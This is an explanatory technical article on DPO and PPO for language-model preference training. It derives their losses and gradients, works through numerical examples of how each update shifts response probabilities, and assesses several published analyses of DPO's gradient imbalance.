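# DPO and PPO in language model alignment: which way their gradients push, what their components do, and what follows for safety training

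## What are DPO and PPO, and what is each trying to optimise?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) are methods for training a language model on human judgements about which of several answers is better. Developers apply them late in training, once the model produces fluent text, to make its answers more useful or to teach it to decline harmful requests. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes answers, a second model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. DPO trains the model directly on a stored set of comparisons, without a scoring stage.

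Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, not on language. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied much the same method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which showed how to turn the goal of RLHF into an ordinary classification loss.

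### A language model as a policy

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, so "the policy" in this literature means the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

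A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability equal to their product, 0.01. Over hundreds of tokens the product becomes extremely small, so researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum of log probabilities. The log probability of the three-token response is about −4.6, and more likely responses have values closer to zero.

Training needs a loss, a number that falls as the model does better on the training examples. The gradient of the loss contains its rate of change with respect to each parameter, and so gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The optimiser repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is a response that a person wrote as a good example for prompt $x$, so each step makes the demonstrated text more likely. Ouyang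 and colleagues began this way, with about 13,000 training prompts. After this stage, developers usually freeze a copy of the model as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and both DPO and PPO discourage the policy from moving far from it.

### From comparisons to a reward

Unlike demonstrations, comparisons contain information about which answers are worse. People also find them fairly easy to give, whereas Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that labellers struggled to give consistent absolute scores. The basic unit of comparison data is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$.

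To get from pairs to a score, both methods normally rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

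Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response about a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it about 95%. The model has to allow for noise because people disagree about which response is better; Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The model is still a fairly strong assumption, because it cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

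Because only differences in reward count, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction, and DPO depends entirely on this.

### The shared objective

Given a reward, one could simply train the policy to maximise it. The trouble is that any learned reward is accurate only for the kind of text that people compared, and a policy under pressure to score well can drift into text where the score means little. RLHF therefore charges the policy for leaving the reference model behind:

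$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of how much higher each response's log probability is under the policy than under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, and it becomes large when the policy often produces text that the reference model would almost never produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence, so a high $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model.

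Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is valid and to preserve some variety in the output. In their style tasks, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they asked labellers to judge only style.

### How PPO pursues the objective

The expected reward is hard to optimise directly because text consists of discrete tokens, and the reward can't be differentiated through the choice of one token over another. PPO uses trial and error instead. In InstructGPT, for example, the pipeline runs as follows.

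1. Train a reward model. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model is a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, which is Bradley–Terry fitted to the pairs.
2. Sample responses. The policy starts as the supervised fine-tuned model and writes responses to a separate set of prompts, about 31,000 in this case, which carry no human labels at all.
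3. Score them. The reward model grades each finished response, and the training code subtracts the penalty, token by token. In total a response earns its reward-model score minus $\beta$ times the amount by which its log probability is higher under the policy than under the reference model. The average of this quantity over the policy's responses is exactly the shared objective.
4. Update the policy. Another network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in a response. The gap between what happened and what the network predicted is the advantage. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far on one batch.

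The policy then samples new responses, and the loop repeats. Ziegler and colleagues ran this loop across two million responses, making four passes over each batch before sampling the next. During training, the computer has to hold up to four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function.

In practice, the objective sometimes has extra terms. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO alone made the model worse at some standard language tasks, so they added a third term to the InstructGPT objective to raise the likelihood of ordinary pretraining text.

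### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues started from the same objective and asked what its solution looks like. The derivation takes four steps.

The first finds the best possible policy. Writing the KL divergence out as an average over the policy's responses and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation, for each prompt, into the minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

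Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$, the normalising constant, makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition the expression above equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second part does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions coincide. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum: the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

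Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. A has probability 0.8 under the reference model and reward 0, while B has probability 0.2 and reward 1. The optimal policy gives B a probability of about 40% at $\beta = 1$, about 65% at $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way for a real model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response.

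The second step turns the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Any reward can thus be read off from the policy that is optimal for it, apart from the awkward $Z(x)$.

In the third step this expression takes the place of both rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. The fourth step is the cancellation. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and disappears. What remains is a probability of preference that contains only the policy and the reference model. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

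$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

The quantity in the inner brackets is the log-ratio margin, which measures how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. In the toy case with $\beta = 0.5$, the margin of B over A is 2. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 1, the reward difference the example began with.

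This loss has the same form as the reward model's, with $\beta$ times a log ratio in place of the reward. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this substitution. Training needs only the log probabilities of stored responses under two networks. The loss also has no explicit KL penalty; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit, entering through the reference model. The algebra shows that the two methods share an optimum under certain conditions, including enough data and a policy flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$, but it does not show that their training steps are similar.

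### Where the responses come from

DPO learns from responses collected beforehand, while PPO learns from responses the policy has just generated. Writers often confuse the two pairs of terms that describe this difference.

On-policy data are responses drawn from the model being trained. Off-policy data come from another source, such as a different model, a human writer or an older version of the same model. Offline training uses a dataset fixed in advance, while online training collects responses during training. *BPO* (2024) stresses that online does not imply on-policy, since an online method can still learn from responses that an earlier version of the model wrote.

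DPO is roughly off-policy and PPO roughly on-policy, and *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this common shorthand. If the reference model wrote the preference pairs, DPO's data are on-policy at the first step and become off-policy as the policy changes. PPO's data also become slightly off-policy whenever the algorithm takes several steps on one batch. Other DPO pairs are off-policy from the start, such as those in the datasets for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3. According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, these datasets take their chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion.

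Researchers also use "online" in different ways. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) classes RLHF as online and DPO as offline, but reports that some researchers count RLHF as offline if its reward model stays fixed. Ziegler and colleagues used "online" to mean collecting new human labels while the policy trained. DPO's loss does not require a fixed dataset either. One can sample new pairs from the current policy, label them and continue training, and *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) points out that an offline algorithm with constantly refreshed data is in effect online. A comparison of "DPO" with "PPO" therefore often changes both the loss and the data.

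### GRPO and current practice

Much recent work replaces PPO with a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO keeps PPO's sampling and clipping but drops the value function, a network typically about as large as the policy. Instead, it samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one response in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. The original version also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

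*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), on language models and Go, calls GRPO widely used, and other 2026 papers apply it to mathematics. Some change the objective described above. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward comes from an automatic check of the final answer instead of a model of human preference, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the KL penalty. These are research papers, so they are weak evidence of what the largest developers run in production. DPO has also stayed in use. Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models that used it or a variant, and recommends that most practitioners working with synthetic preference data start with methods of this kind.

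## Which way does a DPO update push the model?

The DPO loss depends only on the log-ratio margin between the chosen and rejected responses, and it falls as the margin grows. The margin can grow because the chosen response becomes more likely, because the rejected response becomes less likely, or because both become less likely and the rejected one falls further. Which of these happens depends on the gradient and on how the network turns parameter changes into probability changes.

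### The gradient and its three parts

Write $m$ for the log-ratio margin of one preference pair, so that the loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model's log probabilities are constants and drop out. Write $g^+$ for the parameter gradient of the chosen response's log probability and $g^-$ for that of the rejected one. The chain rule then gives

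$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(g^+ - g^-\big)$$

The optimiser steps against the gradient, so the parameters move in the direction that raises $\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$ and away from the direction that raises $\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$. The chosen term is positive learning, which pushes in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, and the rejected term is negative learning, which pushes in the direction opposite to supervised fine-tuning on the rejected response. The loss weight $w = \beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ multiplies both terms.

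Wang and colleagues rewrite the loss as $-w \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + w \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$. The training code recomputes $w$ at every step but treats it as a constant when differentiating. This form has the same gradient as the original, and researchers can measure or change each term separately.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that DPO gives the same weight to both responses in a pair and to every token in them. The tokens share a weight because the log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. If a rejected answer goes wrong only in its last sentence, DPO applies the same downward weight to the correct sentences before it as to the error.

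With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight changes with the margin as follows.

| Log-ratio margin | Loss weight |
|---|---|
| −20 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.0007 |

When training starts from the reference model, every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of $\beta/2$. Even pairs the model already ranks correctly get this weight, because the margin measures change since the reference model, not the ranking itself. A pair's weight then shrinks if its margin rises and grows if its margin falls. Rafailov and colleagues considered this weighting important because a version without it could make the model degenerate.

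The coefficient $\beta$ affects both the size of the first push and how quickly the push shrinks as the margin grows. At $\beta = 0.5$, the weight starts at 0.25, five times its starting value at $\beta = 0.1$, but falls to about 0.00002 at a margin of 20.

The weight also shrinks regardless of how the margin arose. If the rejected response's natural log probability falls by 50 and the chosen response's doesn't change, the pair's weight drops to 0.0007. The chosen response then gets almost no further push, although it is no more likely than at the start. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (Tuan and Wang, 2024) also concludes that DPO stops raising the chosen response's probability once the rejected one has almost no probability left.

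### If every response had its own logit

A simplified model shows what the update would do without any interaction inside the network. Suppose that a prompt has a fixed list of possible responses and that the policy stores a separate adjustable score, or logit, $s_y$ for each. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log \pi(y)}{\partial s_k} = \mathbb{1}[y = k] - \pi(k)$$

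The symbol $\mathbb{1}[y=k]$ equals 1 when $y$ and $k$ are the same response and 0 otherwise.

Positive learning alone would raise the chosen response's logit and lower every other response's logit in proportion to that response's probability. Negative learning alone would lower the rejected response's logit and raise every other response's logit, also in proportion to its probability. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) models negative learning as an ordinary training step with a negative learning rate.

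In DPO the two halves have equal weight, and here their side effects cancel exactly. With learning rate $\eta$, the chosen logit rises by $\eta w$, the rejected logit falls by $\eta w$, and no other logit moves. For a small step, the log probabilities change by

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \approx \eta w\,\big(1 - \pi(y^+) + \pi(y^-)\big)$$
$$\Delta \log \pi(y^-) \approx -\eta w\,\big(1 + \pi(y^+) - \pi(y^-)\big)$$

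The chosen response's log probability always rises, because $\pi(y^+)$ is less than 1. If the chosen response has probability 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the chosen log probability rises by $0.92\,\eta w$ and the rejected one falls by $1.08\,\eta w$. The log probability of every other response falls by $0.08\,\eta w$, only because the probabilities must add up to one.

*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) derives a version of this result for a whole dataset. It assumes that the parameter gradients of different responses' logits are about the same size and nearly orthogonal, so a step that changes one logit barely changes the others. The main justification is that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. For a single pair, the paper's formula reduces to the one above for the chosen response.

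In real training runs, the chosen response often becomes less likely. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open language model, with standard DPO. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 log units, and that of the rejected ones fell by 26.35. Unless a prompt has several competing pairs, the model with separate logits can't produce such a fall in the chosen response at any step size, because the chosen logit never falls relative to another. The fall therefore requires parameters that responses share.

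### What shared parameters change

A language model computes all its probabilities from the same parameters, so a step that lowers one response also moves others. How far depends on $g^+$ and $g^-$, the gradients of the two log probabilities. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that one small step changes the two log probabilities by

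$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx \eta w\,\big(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+ \!\cdot g^-\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \approx \eta w\,\big(g^+ \!\cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2\big)$$

Each squared norm measures how much the push on a response changes that response's own log-probability, and the dot product measures how much the push on one response changes the log-probability of the other. The chosen response's log-probability falls only when the dot product exceeds the chosen response's squared norm.

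Suppose the squared gradient norms are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one. With a dot product of 2, the chosen log probability rises by $2\,\eta w$ and the rejected one falls by $7\,\eta w$. With a dot product of 5, the chosen one falls by $\eta w$ and the rejected one by $4\,\eta w$. The margin still widens by $3\,\eta w$, so the loss improves. If the chosen response had the larger norm, the same dot product could make both log probabilities rise. This approximation excludes only a fall in the chosen log probability combined with a rise in the rejected one, since a dot product can't exceed both squared norms.

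Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response's gradient had the larger norm. When that is so and the two responses' gradients overlap strongly, the update makes both responses less likely. The drop in the chosen response's likelihood is called likelihood displacement, and *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) traces it to pairs whose responses are too similar.

Tuan and Wang analyze the direction of the update token by token. Where the two responses differ and the model's next-token distributions in the two contexts are close, the update raises the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's, and barely changes the logits of the rest of the vocabulary, as in the case of separate logits.

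They conclude that once the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one, DPO lowers the probability of shared tokens in both responses. That conclusion is doubtful because it treats the gradients of the two whole-response probabilities as equal even though the probabilities differ. In log probabilities, the terms for a shared opening cancel exactly, because the same token after the same context appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A word that both responses use after they diverge follows a different context in each, so its terms cancel only partially and its probability can move either way.

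### The gradient-field argument

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* that the DPO loss lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones. This widely repeated claim gives another reason to expect DPO to favour suppression. They think it explains why models trained with DPO learn to avoid bad answers but struggle to produce good ones.

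They describe each response by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Call this ratio $x_1$ for the chosen response and $x_2$ for the rejected one. The loss for one pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\big(1 + (x_2/x_1)^\beta\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1} = -\frac{w}{x_1}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_2} = \frac{w}{x_2}$$

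Here $w$ is the loss weight, as before. The derivatives show that the loss is $x_1/x_2$ times as sensitive to the rejected ratio as to the chosen one. If the chosen response has doubled in probability and the rejected one has halved, then $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, and the loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected ratio. Further training widens this gap. In a paper with no experiments, Feng and colleagues plot the derivatives as a field of arrows and find that where $x_2$ is very small, the arrows point almost entirely towards making it smaller.

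*Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (2024) soon repeated the argument with different symbols, and Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) based a modified loss on it in *SGDPO*.

The derivatives are correct, but the claim about speed doesn't follow from them. The DPO loss depends on the logarithms of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it responds to proportional changes. Raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 changes it by 5%, while lowering $x_2$ from 0.5 to 0.4 changes it by 20%. An equal absolute change has more effect on the loss on the rejected side only because it is a larger proportion of a smaller number.

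The imbalance depends on the choice of coordinates. Multiplying each derivative by its ratio gives the derivative with respect to log probability. At $\beta = 0.1$ and the same point, the derivatives are about −0.023 for $x_1$ and 0.093 for $x_2$. Multiplying them by the ratios, 2 and 0.5, gives about −0.047 and 0.047, which are equal and opposite, as in the DPO gradient earlier.

The optimiser also doesn't move $x_1$ and $x_2$ directly. It updates the parameters, which changes the log probabilities, and a small change in a log probability changes the corresponding ratio in proportion to the ratio's current size. If the chosen log probability rises by 0.01 and the rejected one falls by 0.01, $x_1$ goes from 2 to about 2.02 and $x_2$ from 0.5 to about 0.495. The chosen ratio moves about four times as far as the rejected one, whereas the arrows suggest that the rejected ratio moves farther.

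Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, agree that DPO is balanced in log-probability space, but they treat its imbalance in probability space as a defect that slows the rise of the chosen response. In their example, the chosen response has probability 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, which makes the signal on the rejected response five times as strong as the signal on the chosen one. But with separate logits, a small step from that point adds about $0.092\,\eta w$ to the chosen probability and takes about $0.022\,\eta w$ from the rejected one. Their remedy multiplies the chosen coefficient by a ratio that grows with the policy's preference for the chosen response, up to a cap of 2. This may be useful as extra positive learning, but it unbalances the log-probability gradient.

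Feng and colleagues also use their field to explain why DPO depends on good supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that a poorly tuned model starts where the arrows are small or point the wrong way. But for their plot they set the reference probabilities to 1, which in effect leaves out the reference model. In ordinary DPO, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every pair begins at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, however good or bad that model is.

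Two of their observations remain true without the ratio. The push on the chosen response fades as the margin grows, although the push on the rejected response fades too. They also remark informally that the two pushes counteract each other when the texts are similar, an effect represented by the dot product in Yuan and colleagues' formula.

### Gradient imbalance and InfoPO

Ma and colleagues base their argument on the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities themselves. The ratio of the derivative for the chosen response to the one for the rejected response has size $\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$. They call a loss balanced if the two derivatives are equal and opposite. DPO fails this test, but they say the loss for PPO's reward model passes it.

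The contrast arises because the reward model's loss is differentiated with respect to the reward, while DPO's is differentiated with respect to the response probabilities. DPO is just as balanced when its loss is differentiated with respect to its own counterpart of the reward, $\beta$ times the log ratio. Even with respect to probabilities, the derivative is larger for the rejected response only in pairs where the policy already assigns the chosen response a higher probability.

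Another part of their analysis holds up. In a simulation with 100 possible responses, they compared DPO with a loss that is balanced in their sense. When they drew training pairs uniformly, DPO could concentrate its updates on responses far from those the model tended to produce. When they drew pairs from the model's own distribution, the two losses behaved similarly. In any coordinates, DPO's weight does not account for how often the policy would write either response. But this is about which pairs count most, not about whether DPO favours suppression within a pair.

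Their account of unfamiliar responses is less consistent. In the introduction, they say gradient imbalance causes DPO to give too much probability to responses outside the training data, but they later prove that in many cases DPO does this less than a balanced loss. Their modified loss, Balanced-DPO, beat DPO in tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. But it also splits a single $\beta$ between the two halves, which makes each coefficient about half as large, so the tests don't isolate the effect of balance.

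*InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) works with parameter gradients, which the optimiser uses to update the model. It writes the rejected term as $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$ and argues that this becomes extremely large as the probability in the denominator approaches zero. But the fraction equals $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$, and a small denominator doesn't by itself make it explode, because the numerator shrinks too.

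For a single token with probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the logits has a length of at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$. This length is at most about 0.014 for a token with probability 0.99, and between 1 and 1.41 for a token with probability near zero, depending on how the remaining probability is spread. Backpropagation through the rest of the network multiplies this gradient by further terms, but none of them adds a factor of $1/p$.

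So unlikely text produces larger gradients than likely text, up to a limit. A sounder account of the imbalance is that the two log probabilities have equal coefficients but their gradients can differ in size. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. Their gradient can stay large and noisy even when the loss is small, and the shrinking weight often fails to suppress it. The weight can't correct the imbalance anyway, because it multiplies both gradients equally. It also doesn't start out smaller for a rejected response that was very unlikely under the reference model, because every pair starts with a margin of zero.

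The loss that Xiao and colleagues propose does shrink the rejected term, though they overstate the problem. It adds $\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$ to the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response. The coefficient on $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$ is that same ratio, which starts at 1 and drops to about 0.007 once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 5, while the coefficient on the chosen response stays at 1.

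## Which way does a PPO update push the model?

A PPO update raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of tokens that led to less. The policy has just generated these tokens itself, so the direction of the update is harder to predict from the data than it is with DPO. That direction depends on the policy's current outputs, the reward model's scores for them, and the value function's predictions of those scores.

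### The policy gradient

Leave the prompt out of the notation, and let $R(y)$ be everything a response earns, which is its reward-model score minus its KL penalty. The policy's average reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) R(y)$. Because $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

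This is the policy gradient. To estimate it, the training code samples responses, computes the gradient of each one's log probability and multiplies it by the reward. It doesn't need to differentiate through the reward model or the choice of tokens. The KL penalty inside $R$ depends on $\theta$, but differentiating it only adds a multiple of $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)]$, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one.

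For the same reason, subtracting any baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The difference $A(y) = R(y) - b$ is the advantage. Suppose all rewards lie between 1 and 3. Without a baseline, every sampled response gets an upward push, and the policy improves only because better responses get a bigger one. With the average reward as the baseline, below-average responses get a downward push, and the gradient estimate is usually much less noisy. The advantages then average to zero over the policy's own responses, so positive and negative learning have equal total weight, as they do in a DPO pair.

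The simplified model with a separate logit for each response shows where the probability goes. With the average reward as the baseline, the expected change in the logit of response $k$ is

$$\Delta s_k = \eta\, \pi(k)\, A(k)$$

Suppose three responses have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 1. The average reward is 0.3, and the expected logit changes are $-0.21\eta$, $0.14\eta$ and $0.07\eta$. The last two responses earn the same reward, but the logit of the more common one rises twice as much because the policy samples it twice as often. DPO, by contrast, moves the logits of a stored pair by $\eta w$ however rare the responses are. PPO can't learn from an excellent answer that the policy never samples, and it does almost nothing to suppress text that the policy never samples.

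### Credit for each token

A reward model scores only finished responses, so PPO has to divide the credit among the tokens. In the usual arrangement, which Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, the score arrives at the last token and every token pays its own share of the KL penalty:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

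The value function $V(s_t)$ predicts the reward still to come, given the prompt and the tokens before position $t$. If the prediction rises after a token, that token probably helped. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) first computes this change for each token and then adds the changes at later tokens, with weights that shrink with distance:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

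The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later changes count. In an example without a KL penalty or discounting, a three-token response ends with a score of 0. The value function predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after a promising first token and 0.2 after a bad second one.

| Token | Prediction before | Prediction or score after | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
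|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At $\lambda = 0$, the update pushes the first token up even though the response failed. At $\lambda = 1$, each advantage is the final score minus the prediction before that token, so the update pushes all three tokens down. A low $\lambda$ assigns credit to individual tokens more precisely but relies on the value function being right, while a high $\lambda$ relies on the actual outcome, which is noisier.

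Errors in the value function can also affect whole responses. The Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between rewards for the same prompt, so a reward model might score all answers to one prompt around 5 and all answers to another around −2. Wu, Zhu and colleagues prove that, with the same starting value function, adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards changes PPO's update but not DPO's. If the value function predicts 2 where typical scores are 5, even fairly poor answers get a positive advantage. This error averages out over many samples, but an update on a single batch makes the answers in that batch more likely.

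### The importance ratio and clipping

Sampling text is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the text. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio between the new policy and the old one:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The unclipped objective is the average of $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$, and each token contributes $\rho_t \hat{A}_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ to its gradient. At the first step every ratio is 1, which gives the ordinary policy gradient. If a token had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it and now has 0.15, its ratio is 1.5, and its gradient counts one and a half times as much. The ratio doesn't account for changes in how likely the policy is to reach that point in the response, so the correction works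 only while the current policy is close to the one that sampled the response.

Schulman and colleagues warn that repeated steps on the plain policy-gradient loss often cause destructively large updates. Their remedy is the clipped objective

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With their suggested value, $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with an advantage of 1 contributes $\rho_t$ until the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that point it contributes 1.2 whatever happens, so its gradient is zero. A token with an advantage of −1 stops contributing a gradient once its ratio is below 0.8.

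| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | pushes up | pushes up | no gradient |
| Negative | no gradient | pushes down | pushes down |

The minimum in the formula makes the table asymmetrical. If a token with a positive advantage has become less likely, perhaps as a side effect of updates to other tokens, its ratio may have fallen to 0.7. The formula uses the unclipped value, 0.7, because it is smaller than the clipped value, 0.8, so the gradient pushes the token's probability back up. Clipping removes the effect of a change in the ratio only when that change would improve the objective.

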